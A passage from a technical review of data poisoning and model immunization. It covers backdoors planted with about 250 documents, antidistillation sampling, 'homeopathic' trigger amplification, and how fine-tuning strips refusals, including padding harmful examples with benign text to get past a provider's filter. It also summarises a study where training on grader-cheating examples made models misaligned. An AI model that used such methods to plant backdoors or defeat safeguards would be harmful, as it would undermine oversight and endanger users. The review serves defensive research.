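The picture gets a perturbation with the usual limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the question gets a few extra words, called the trigger. As with error-minimising noise, MMGuard picks both to make the example as easy as possible to fit. It then adds a second term to the loss:

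loss = λ₁ · (training loss) + λ₂ · (binding loss)

The binding loss concerns attention, the step in which a model weights each earlier token when predicting the next one. In one version, this loss is low when the answer draws mainly on the trigger and the most heavily perturbed parts of the image. A model that learns to rely on these should do badly on clean examples, which have neither. The developers added this term because pretraining can otherwise weaken the shortcut, as it did in the tests on image classifiers.

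Protection was strong when the trainer used the same model as the protector, with accuracy often falling to about the level before fine-tuning or below it. On five models that the protector had not used, every version of MMGuard lowered accuracy on all six question sets, but always by less than 9 percentage points. A Llama model, for instance, correctly answered 2.5 percent of questions about scanned documents before fine-tuning, 69 percent after training on clean data, and 63.5 percent after training on protected data, so the trainer still got more than nine tenths of the improvement.

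Purifying both the pictures and the text reduced the gap to less than 4 points. Diluting the protected data with clean data left only a small effect.

The added words also make the text worse for readers. Three people and three language models rated the questions on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average fell from 2.9 to 2.0 for naturalness and from 2.7 to 2.3 for how easily a person could answer them. A publisher who strongly objects to scraping might accept this loss of quality, but would get very little protection in return.

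### Answers poisoned by the model's own provider

A protector has much more control when it writes all the training data itself. A company whose model answers questions for paying customers is in this position, because a customer can collect thousands of answers, together with the reasoning that leads to them, and train a smaller model on them. This is called distillation, with the company's model as the teacher and the smaller model as the student. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that distilled models often lose the teacher's safety training.

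Antidistillation sampling, introduced by Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, poisons the reasoning while the teacher writes it. A language model writes by giving every possible next token v a probability and drawing one at random. The method changes the odds, so that the chance of drawing v is proportional to

exp( log p_T(v) / τ + λ · Δ(v) )

Here p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, τ (the temperature) controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the poison. Δ(v) estimates how much worse a student would become at a chosen task, such as mathematics, after a training step on v. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, with τ = 1 and λ = 0.5. If Δ is 0 for the first and 2 for the second, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64, so the second, harmful token is now more likely.

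Measuring Δ directly would take a trial training step for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a surrogate student whose weights are θ:

1. They compute once, in advance, the gradient g of the surrogate's loss on the chosen task. Moving the weights in the direction of g makes the surrogate worse at the task.
2. They keep a second copy of the surrogate with the weights θ + εg, where ε is a very small number. This copy is slightly worse at mathematics.
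3. For each candidate token they compute Δ(v) = [ log p(v; θ + εg) − log p(v; θ) ] / ε.

If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token moves the student toward the worse copy. This shortcut is mathematically sound for very small training steps and takes only two runs of the surrogate per word.

In the experiments, the teacher had seven billion parameters. The surrogate and the student had three billion each and came from different model families. The poisoned reasoning left the student worse at school mathematics than it had been before distillation, while the teacher still solved 70 percent of the problems. Simply making the teacher's output more random harmed the student as much, but cut the teacher's accuracy to 20 percent.

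The teacher's accuracy overstates its usefulness to customers, because they also read the reasoning. One teacher answered about 71 percent of questions correctly, but in one sample its reasoning about a painter's income was the word "fiber" repeated many times, followed by an apology that it couldn't help with sales calculations and then the correct total. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method can also make a teacher switch languages partway through an English question. Such text is a nuisance to honest customers and easy for a trainer to spot. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting the finished reasoning instead, so that people can still follow it but student models learn less from it.

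*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) raises the most serious objection. Earlier tests measured the student straight after distillation, but a capable trainer would continue with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Javaheri and colleagues distilled a half-billion-parameter student from reasoning with three levels of poison, which lowered the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. The poison made the student worse at first. After reinforcement learning, the students given the two lower doses performed almost as well as one trained on clean reasoning, and better than one that had skipped distillation. Only the highest dose did lasting damage, and it made the teacher too inaccurate for any company to sell.

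Reinforcement learning could repair the student model because software can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Someone removing a model's refusals can similarly use a program to reward compliance, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. Hazardous laboratory work can't be checked quickly or cheaply, so errors from poisoned text would probably last longer in that area.

The method is also of limited use against the people this proposal targets. It can't protect an open-weight model's own answers, because whoever runs the model can switch the adjustment off. It could hinder someone who uses a closed model's answers to train an open one, but a company that recognises dangerous questions can refuse to answer them, which is safer than giving subtly bad answers.

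### The missing direct experiment

None of these experiments measures whether a malicious fine-tune fails when the fine-tuner is given poisoned or decoy data on a harmful subject. In related work, developers train their own models on false documents about dangerous subjects, but they control the training. The finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor is about adding a hidden behaviour, not preventing a model from learning something.

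Researchers could run a direct test without dangerous material. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in, and a harmless craft or branch of chemistry with long, checkable procedures would work even better. The researchers would start with an open-weight model that had seen little about the subject, because a model that has already learned the right temperature for a procedure may not learn a wrong one. They would then collect accurate documents, make decoys by changing critical details, and fine-tune the model on mixtures with poison fractions from zero to 100 percent.

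Whether the decoys give the same false answer probably matters as much as how many there are. Suppose 60 of 100 documents give a false temperature. If each gives a different one, the true temperature appears 40 times and each false one once, so the model will probably learn the truth. If all 60 give the same false temperature, the model will probably learn that instead. Consistent decoys should be much more effective, but a single published correction could expose all of them. The experiment should test both kinds.

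The test also needs trainers who try to overcome the poisoning. One group could train on whatever it finds, another could use a separate language model to look for contradictions, and a third could have a small set of documents it knows to be accurate. Ideally, these trainers would be an independent team with a fixed budget and a reward for success, and nobody would tell them which documents were false.

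Ordinary exam questions would measure the result poorly, because a procedure usually fails if any critical step is wrong. If a model gets each of ten such steps right 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole procedure right only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Poison that hardly affects an exam score might therefore still ruin most attempts. The researchers should also record whether the trainers noticed the failure. To measure weak resistance, they should record how much extra data and money the trainers needed to match a model trained on clean text.

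In the most important control, researchers remove the documents they would otherwise have falsified. If the model does just as badly without them, withholding information works as well as poisoning it and doesn't mislead anyone. Falsified documents are worth their risks only if they reduce performance more than removal does, for example by overriding the accurate documents that remain.

A smaller experiment could test how a decoy dataset affects refusals. Researchers would pair dangerous requests with confident but useless answers, as a protector might in a dataset posted under an attractive name. I expect the decoy would backfire, because this sort of fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to comply, and a model that complies can draw on what it learned in pretraining. The experiment would have to measure both how often the model refuses and whether its answers are correct, since a decoy that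 lowers the refusal rate but leaves the model's knowledge intact would help the malicious fine-tuner.

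## How much poisoned data is needed: theory and large-scale experiments

The amount of poisoned data needed depends on the goal. A theoretical analysis from 2023 finds that making a model fail in a chosen way can take more poisoned data than clean data. Experiments from October 2025 find that about 250 poisoned documents plant a hidden fault in a language model, however much clean text surrounds them. A protector usually has the first goal, which takes more poisoned data.

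### A threshold for general failure

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) ask whether any poisoned data could cause training to produce a specific bad model chosen by the poisoner.

Each training example pulls on the weights, in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. Training settles where the pulls cancel out. The bad weights w are therefore reachable only if the poisoner can find data for which

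(1 − λ) · g(clean) + λ · g(poison) = 0

Here λ is the poison fraction and g is the average gradient at w. The clean examples move the model away from the bad weights, and the poisoned examples must cancel that movement.

In some models, there is a limit to how strongly a poisoned example can pull on the weights during training. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, gives each example a score t, which is positive if the classification is right, and a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−t) for the correct label. Along the direction of w, the bad model's weights, a poisoned example pulls with strength t · (1 − p). This is small when t is near zero, and small again when t is large, because 1 − p shrinks faster than t grows. The maximum is about 0.28, at a score of about 1.28. The bad model misclassifies the clean examples, and a clean example with a score of −s pulls the other way with strength s/(1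 + e^−s), which grows without limit as s increases.

Suppose the bad model gives every clean example a score of −1. Each clean example then pulls with strength 0.73, so the poisoner needs at least 0.73/0.28, or 2.6, poisoned examples for every clean one. That is a poison fraction of at least 72 percent, however the poisoned examples are designed. If the scores are only −0.1, the pull drops to 0.05, and a poison fraction of 16 percent could be enough. Both models get every clean example wrong, but the poisoner needs more poison to make the model more confidently wrong. The calculation assumes that poisoned examples can take any values.

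Lu and colleagues checked the formula on a toy dataset of 200 points. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero only once the amount of poison reached the calculated threshold. Least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, has no such threshold. An example's influence on the model grows without limit as its values get more extreme, so even a tiny share of extreme examples can outweigh the clean data.

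For neural networks the formula gives only a minimum, and reaching it does not guarantee success. Lu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that scored 95 percent on CIFAR-10 and picked bad weights that scored about 22 points lower. The version of the formula that predicted their results best put the threshold at 1.29 poisoned pictures per clean one. The strict minimum was about a quarter of that. They then built poisoned pictures to steer training toward those weights:

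| Poisoned pictures per 100 clean ones | Poison fraction | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14 points |
| 10 | 9% | 16 points |
| 100 | 50% | 18 points |
| 129 | 56% | 20 points |

Damage therefore begins well below the threshold, and a small amount of poison causes most of it. But even when poisoned pictures outnumbered clean ones, the network classified 75 percent of test pictures correctly. The experiment also favored the poisoner, because the poisoned pictures could contain values that no real picture has. In a test on handwritten digits with equal amounts of poisoned and clean data, keeping the values in the normal range reduced the damage to a small image network from 24 points to 13.

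Unlearnable examples are the special case in which λ is 1. With no clean data to counteract the poisoned data, a network can perform near chance level, as it did in the laboratory tests.

### 250 documents for a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest poisoning experiment on language models at the time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They ran every combination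 three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict. If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The team had each poisoned model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

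With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The effect was the same across model sizes, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

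Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless three Latin-sounding trigger words followed the request. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples it took to implant the backdoor. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service.

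A backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened slowly as the team continued training on clean text. The later training that turns a model into an assistant removed the backdoors planted in pretraining, although the team tested this only on fairly small models.

The poison did not damage the model's other abilities. The model with the German backdoor scored within one percentage point of its unpoisoned version on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge.

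### Why the clean data resists one goal and not the other

The threshold condition of Lu and colleagues accounts for the difference, although they did not study backdoors. A backdoored model is right about clean text, so the clean examples produce almost no gradient at its weights. If g(clean) is close to zero, so is the threshold. A model that fails at everything is wrong about every clean example, so they all push training away from its weights, and the threshold is higher. This explains why the poison fraction hardly matters for a backdoor, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed is around 250. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to be trained on the poison in a certain number of separate steps.

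Research on algorithmic collective action puts both goals into one formula. It studies groups of people who coordinate changes to their own data in order to steer a company's model. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, describe the company's training data as a mixture,

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

where α is the group's share of the data, P* is the group's altered data and P₀ is everyone else's. The group plants a signal, such as an unusual character in its members' CVs, and pairs it with a label of its choice. Its success S is the share of inputs with the signal to which the trained model gives that label.

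*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) gives a lower bound on S. For a single group and a classifier that fits its data perfectly, the bound simplifies to

S ≥ 1 − ξ · Δ · (1 − α)/α

Here ξ (xi) is how common the signal already is in other people's data, and Δ, which is at most 1, is how strongly those data favour a different label. In the worst case, Δ is 1. A group that wants a guaranteed success rate of 90 percent then needs a share of at least ξ/(ξ + 0.1):

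| How common the signal is in other people's data | Share of the data the group needs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| Every input | 91% |

A trigger phrase that nobody else uses belongs in the top row. Making a model fail in general belongs in the bottom row because the "signal" is then every ordinary input, and the group's data has to outweigh everyone else's on all of them. The same distinction applies to Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed spoiled text to AI companies' web crawlers, so the 250-document result does not imply that a few hundred pages could make a model worse in general.

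The simplified bound assumes unlimited data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) replaces it with a guarantee that a group can compute from the data it holds. The guaranteed success rises in steps as the group grows. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) recalculated the guarantee for planting a signal and found that it rose from zero to its maximum as the group grew from about 6 to 16 percent of the population. Real groups may need a smaller share, since the guarantee is a worst case. In experiments with tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs, Hardt's team found that very small groups could have considerable influence.

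Coordination also matters. *Sync or Sink* (2025) restates the original guarantee as applying to a single, perfectly coordinated group. The version for several groups has an extra term that can lower each group's guarantee as the others grow. Artists, publishers and parents who each use a different protection tool look more like several groups than one.

A protector could try to cause general failure with less poisoned data by targeting a single subject. False documents about a rare procedure compete only with accurate documents about that procedure, so they might need to make up only a tiny share of a training set of billions of pages. Nightshade relies on the same idea when it targets the word "dog". But this advantage largely disappears in a malicious fine-tune. The fine-tuner has collected the data to teach that one subject, so the subject is no longer rare, and the protector again needs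 about as large a share of poisoned data as the entries near the bottom of the table.

### Larger models need fewer examples

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's size affects how quickly it learns bad behaviour. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them harmful. In one set, the harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests, and the rest were passages from books. The team then gave each model 50 other dangerous requests and scored its answers from 0 to 1 for how specific, convincing and compliant they were.

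Larger models generally learned more harmful behaviour from the same data. The trend was statistically significant for dangerous requests and for a political bias, but not for a backdoor that inserted security holes into code. The Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether its large versions are unusually robust or its smallest one is unusually vulnerable.

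This is mostly bad news for protectors. In the test with dangerous requests, the harmful examples are what a malicious fine-tuner wants the model to learn, and the book passages are filler. The models learned to comply even though filler made up at least 98 percent of the data. The test therefore gives no evidence that a protector could prevent this by diluting the harmful examples with filler.

Harmless filler can even help the fine-tuner. OpenAI's automatic checks blocked an attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o on harmful examples alone, but allowed the same examples when the other 98 percent of the training data was harmless text. After this fine-tuning, the model refused 4 percent of dangerous requests, down from 94 percent.

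A larger model would presumably also learn faster from a protector's false examples. But it would learn faster from the fine-tuner's accurate examples too, so the trend does not clearly favour either side.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data normally weakens poison or has no effect on it, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reported an exception in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through such unrelated data.

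A copy fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users. After this training, the copy answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. With twenty times as many poisoned lists, the copy answered in German at most 4 percent of the time.

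The likely explanation is that the poisoned lists leave open what the German goes with. It could be the task of continuing numbers or the name Michael, since the two always occur together. Training tends to attribute it to the task, which takes up more of each example, and the effect disappears when the user asks about something else. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, so only the name remains as an explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for L, the share of the trait that the copy shows when a prompt contains the name:

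L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. For illustration, the team set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76 percent. Adding unrelated clean data, for which q is 0, leaves L at 3 percent.

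The effect extends to harmful behaviour. The team fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating on a marking scheme, each with a prompt asking for a solution that would simply pass. Before fine-tuning, 4.3 percent of the model's answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned, for example hostile or dangerous. The figure rose to 6.7 percent after fine-tuning on these examples alone, and to 15.7 percent when honest answers to similar tasks made up four fifths of the training set. The figure did not rise under a normal prompt.

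A trainer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone may therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. The clean data strengthened the behaviour by tying it to the trigger, and the model worked normally for everyone except Michael. This would help a protector only if the trigger were certain to appear whenever somebody misused the model.

### Half clean, half unlearnable

In earlier tests, mixing clean pictures with unlearnable ones cancelled most of the protection. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If 90 of 100 indistinguishable pictures show cats and 10 show dogs, the best classifier always answers "cat", so the Bayes error is 10 percent.

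Their method changes pictures, within the usual size limit, so that different classes become harder to tell apart. It runs each picture through a surrogate network, looks at the labels of the pictures with the most similar features, and estimates the Bayes error from how mixed those labels are. It then adjusts the pictures step by step to raise the estimate. On CIFAR-10 the estimate rose from 6 to 25 percent. The accuracies on ordinary test pictures were as follows:

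| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pictures clean | 95.1% |
| The clean half alone | 91.2% |
| The clean half, plus the other half with error-minimising noise | 92.5% |
| The clean half, plus the other half altered by the new method | 69.7% |
| All pictures altered by the new method | 28.1% |

In a mixture, images with the older noise helped performance slightly. With the new method, adding the altered half lowered performance by 21 points compared with leaving it out.

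However, an attentive trainer would leave out the poisoned half, which brings accuracy back to 91.2 percent, four points below the result for all clean data. The trainer doesn't need to understand the poison, only to train once with the suspect pictures and once without them, then compare the results on some clean ones. Half of CIFAR-10 is still 25,000 pictures, so discarding half would hurt more if the trainer started with only twenty pictures. A trainer who can't separate the two halves might use adversarial training, which reached 74.5 percent accuracy in the team's test.

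The guarantee is also weaker than the word "provably" in the title suggests. Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure, with small enough steps, never lowers the estimated Bayes error, but this estimate depends on the features of one surrogate network. People can still tell which altered pictures show cats, so the true Bayes error, which is the error of the best possible classifier, has hardly changed. A better network could in principle learn to tell them apart too.

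### What certified learnability guarantees

All the accuracies so far come from trainers that somebody happened to try. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, look for a cap that also holds for trainers nobody has tried. They call it certified learnability and compute it in three steps:

1. They train a surrogate network on the unlearnable pictures.
2. They add random noise to all of its weights, 1,000 separate times, and measure how well each of the resulting networks classifies clean pictures.
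3. They take an accuracy that very few of these networks exceed and report it as the cap.

The size of the noise is σ (sigma). The theorem concerns networks whose weights are random draws of this kind, but around a centre that may lie up to a distance η (eta) from the surrogate's weights. Such a network stays under the cap with a probability of at least q, as long as the cap in step 3 sits at the quantile

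q̄ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1, the quantile is 0.994, so only about six in 1,000 of the noisy networks may exceed the cap. For CIFAR-10, the cap came out at just under 14 percent, not far above chance.

This guarantee is appealing because it makes no assumption about the trainer's method, only about where the trainer's weights end up. But it treats those weights as a random draw, while training searches for weights that work. Good weights can lie close to bad ones even if random noise almost never produces the good ones.

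Wang and colleagues' own experiments provide evidence for this. A classifier they trained in the ordinary way on their unlearnable pictures scored 12 percent. Fine-tuning it on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 raised the score to 72 percent, and most of the recovery required moving the weights a distance of only about 1. The same fine-tuning raised the surrogate's score from 11 to just 13 percent, but the team had trained the surrogate to tolerate noise in its weights, which an unauthorised trainer has no reason to do. Someone who starts from a pretrained model would probably end up with weights even less like the surrogate's.

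The certificate also applies only when every example in the dataset is poisoned. Wang and colleagues write that a small share of their poisoned images in a clean dataset would not hinder training. They consider this an advantage because it spares authorised users, but it also spares malicious ones.

### Who sets the poison fraction

In all these experiments, the researchers chose how much of the data to poison, but in a malicious fine-tune that choice belongs to the fine-tuner. Someone who removes a chat model's refusals with ten examples they wrote themselves is using no poisoned data, so no threshold or guarantee applies.

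A fine-tuner who needs a few hundred examples from the web has nearly as much control. Even if protectors had poisoned half of the available material on a subject, which is far more than any campaign is likely to achieve, someone who wanted 300 clean examples would have to look through only about 600. At a minute each, that would take ten hours, and software could do much of the checking.

This assumes that the fine-tuner can recognise the poison. A detector or a trial run will often reveal poisoned pictures, but a novice collecting hazardous technical knowledge may not recognise false instructions, and so may collect them at whatever rate they occur. Fine-tuning on such knowledge may also require far more text than anyone can read, up to the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used. Protectors have their best chance of influencing the poison fraction in this case, although the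 fine-tuner can still lower it by using only textbooks and journals published before the poisoning began.

A protector can still reach a poison fraction of 100 percent by altering every available picture of one person, or by publishing a decoy dataset that a fine-tuner downloads and uses without adding other data.

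## Tests of protecting the model instead of the data

A fine-tuner can avoid poisoned data by finding clean copies or writing new examples, but still needs a model to start from. Model immunization protects that model by changing its weights before release.

Zheng and Yeh (2023) argue in *IMMA* that protecting the model also places the work on the developer, who should be responsible for it. With Glaze or Mist, every artist has to treat every picture before posting it, while a developer would only have to treat the model. Licences that forbid misuse and filters that block sexual images are poor substitutes because users can ignore the licences and delete the filters.

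### A deliberately bad starting point

IMMA, which Zheng and Yeh tested on Stable Diffusion, simulates a fine-tuner and then makes that fine-tuner's job harder. It looks for

max over θ of L(x₁; θ, φ*), where φ* is the φ that minimises L(x₂; θ, φ)

Here θ is the weights the developer will release, φ is the parameters the fine-tuner trains (such as LoRA matrices), and L is the ordinary training loss. The pictures x₁ and x₂ are separate samples of the concept the developer wants to block. The problem has the same form as the one for cloaked pictures, except that the protector changes the weights instead of the pictures.

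An exact solution would again take too much computing, so IMMA alternates between two short steps:

1. The simulated fine-tuner takes one training step on pictures of the concept, continuing from the previous round.
2. IMMA adjusts θ to raise the fine-tuner's loss on other pictures of the same concept. It changes only the layers that connect the caption to the picture.

The simulation was necessary. When Zheng and Yeh left it out and only raised the loss, the model also produced poor pictures after fine-tuning on unrelated subjects.

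The first tests of IMMA used models from which a concept had been erased, meaning they had been trained not to draw it. Erasure alone is easy to reverse. Across ten kinds of object, such as parachutes and churches, a classifier found the erased object in 1.3 percent of the pictures the model drew when asked for it. After brief fine-tuning with LoRA, the figure was 45.5 percent without IMMA and 2.2 percent with it. However, IMMA also made the model worse at drawing the nine other objects, on which accuracy fell from 71 to 49 percent.

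In tests on eight artists' styles, IMMA made the imitations about 24 percent less similar to the reference pictures on two automatic measures and 6 percent less similar on a third. All 30 survey participants found the unprotected model's imitations closer to the style and better in quality.

IMMA was less effective at blocking subjects that the model had never seen. With DreamBooth, it lowered the average similarity for ten objects by 2 or 12 percent, depending on the measure, and the similarity rose for two of the objects. Compressing the training pictures defeated Mist, but IMMA still worked because Zheng and Yeh had included compressed pictures in the simulation.

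IMMA also needs pictures of whatever it blocks. A developer can collect paintings by a well-known artist, but not photographs of every private person someone might want to humiliate. Zheng and Yeh mostly blocked one concept at a time, and a later version of the method handles small groups of artists.

### Why badly scaled curvature slows training

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically what makes a starting point bad. Their explanation is based on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves.

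Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is

L = ½ (100a² + b²)

The loss is lowest when both weights are zero. The curvature is 100 for a and 1 for b. The condition number, κ (kappa), is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, so here it is 100. Each training step subtracts the slope times a step size η (eta) from each weight, which turns a into (1 − 100η)a and b into (1 − η)b.

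If η is 0.03, every step multiplies a by −2 and training breaks down. The same happens for any step size above 0.02. A step size of 0.01 brings a to zero at once, but each step then shrinks b by only 1 percent. The steep direction forces the trainer to take small steps, and small steps make little progress in the shallow direction. The table shows how many steps b needs to shrink to a hundredth of its starting value when the step size is 1/κ:

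| Condition number κ | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 44 |
| 100 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 4,603 |

More generally, for a loss with a single lowest point and steady curvature, the squared distance to the best weights after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times its starting value.

A developer wants a high condition number for harmful tasks only. Zheng and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the fine-tuner freezes the model and trains a new linear classifier on its features. The curvature is then

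H = θᵀKθ

where θ is the part of the model that produces the features, and K describes how the fine-tuner's data vary. The developer controls θ. Suppose there are two features, with curvatures of 100 and 1 on harmless data and 1 and 100 on harmful data, so κ is 100 for both. If the developer makes the first feature ten times smaller, its curvature falls by a factor of 100. The harmless task now has curvatures of 1 and 1, and trains in a single step. The harmful task has 0.01 and 100, so its condition number has risen to 10,000.

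This works only because the two datasets vary in different directions. If they varied in the same directions, any change of scale would affect both tasks alike. The approach may therefore work less well for hazardous knowledge, since text about dangerous biology probably resembles text about ordinary biology much more than cats resemble cars.

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if the condition number rises a lot for the harmful task, does not rise for the harmless one, and the model still does the harmless task well. On house-price data, their method raised the "harmful" task's condition number 19-fold and cut the harmless task's to about a twentieth. IMMA raised both, by factors of 7 and 3.5. Zheng and colleagues also tested two image networks, with recognizing car models as the harmful task. A vision transformer's condition number for cars rose about eightfold, and its general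 accuracy went up slightly. ResNet-18's condition number rose only 2.4-fold, and its general accuracy fell from 68 to 62 percent. The theory covers linear models, and a real fine-tuner usually trains more than the last layer.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, object that a high condition number is not enough. In the two-weight example, with both weights starting at 1, one step of size 0.01 reduces the loss from 50.5 to 0.49. The weight b has hardly moved, but a fine-tuner cares about the loss, and 99 percent of it is gone. To prevent this, the slope of the harmful loss must also be small at the released weights, so that a step of harmful training barely lowers that loss. Error-minimising noise also works by making the slope small, but it does so through the data.

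### Methods for language models

Rosati and co-authors' 2024 framework, which distinguishes strong from weak resistance, also requires resistance to generalise to harmful data that the developer did not use when immunising the model. Developers can't meet this condition just by testing against their own simulated attacker.

Three methods for language models come up repeatedly in the tests:

- TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, then adjusts the original weights so that the model still prefers refusals afterwards. A second term in the loss keeps its answers to harmless text close to those of the original model. This is IMMA's two-level idea applied to refusals.
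- RepNoise tries to remove the useful information from the model's internal representation of harmful text by pushing it toward random noise.
- SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It trains the weights until the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for ordinary tasks, so that a step toward one is a step back from the other.

SEAM comes closest to the goal of defensive data poisoning, because it is meant to leave the fine-tuner with a broken model. But the fine-tuner would notice the damage quickly and could go back to the original weights and try something else.

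### What independent tests found

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared 21 open-weight models, five of them with added safeguards, under nine kinds of attack. For each model and attack, they searched for the most damaging settings, which a single fixed test would miss. They scored answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, using the same criteria as Bowen and colleagues. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its capabilities poses little threat.

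Every model failed, regardless of its family, size or safeguards, because at least one attack raised its score above 0.74. The model with TAR had a worst score 0.12 lower than the same model without it, but it scored only 18 percent on the general knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the original. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven safeguards themselves, including TAR, to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks.

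Safeguards did better against a much weaker attack that used short training and only a small share of harmful data. After some tuning, a method called Booster reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 and another's from 0.56 to 0.41. Immunization may therefore help when people weaken a model's refusals by accident or make a single low-effort attempt to remove them. Most of the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, but two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, were just as easy to tamper with.

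*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that models protected by TAR or SEAM can often be made to give harmful answers without any fine-tuning, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Poisoned fine-tuning data has the same limitation, since it can't remove what a model learned in pretraining.

Two other papers from 2026 help explain why the makers' own tests looked so much better. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods, including IMMA and the condition-number method. It measured how much immunization reduces the similarity between a fine-tuned model's pictures and an artist's style. When the attacker behaved like the one IMMA simulates, the reduction was 18 to 24 percent for five artists. When the attacker used different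 data, different training settings or a slightly altered copy of the weights, the reduction shrank for all five. In one case it fell from 24 percent to below zero, so the immunized model imitated the artist slightly better than an ordinary model did. For a version that protects several artists at once, the average reduction fell from 21 percent to minus 5 percent.

CLAMP, a newer method, still reduced similarity by at least 17 percent for one artist under every variation, although its effect for other artists nearly vanished. Li and colleagues also let the defender prepare for a wider range of attackers, but this did not restore the protection. IMMA's original tests showed that its protection carries over from one fine-tuning method to another, but they covered only a small part of what an attacker can vary. Cloaked pictures have a similar weakness, because a perturbation computed on one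 surrogate model often fails on another.

Nguyen and colleagues found that protection wears off as training continues. Their method, BECON, combines a high condition number with a plateau. In one experiment, where a fifth of the training data was harmful, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 24 percent of malicious prompts. Adding only the high condition number reduced this to 20 percent, adding only the plateau reduced it to 10 percent, and adding both reduced it to 4 percent.

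They also gave an attacker the weights and trained on harmful data alone. These are the shares of harmful answers after the shortest and the longest training:

| Method | Shortest training | Longest training |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 43% | 55% |
| RepNoise | 13% | 56% |
| BECON | 1% | 53% |

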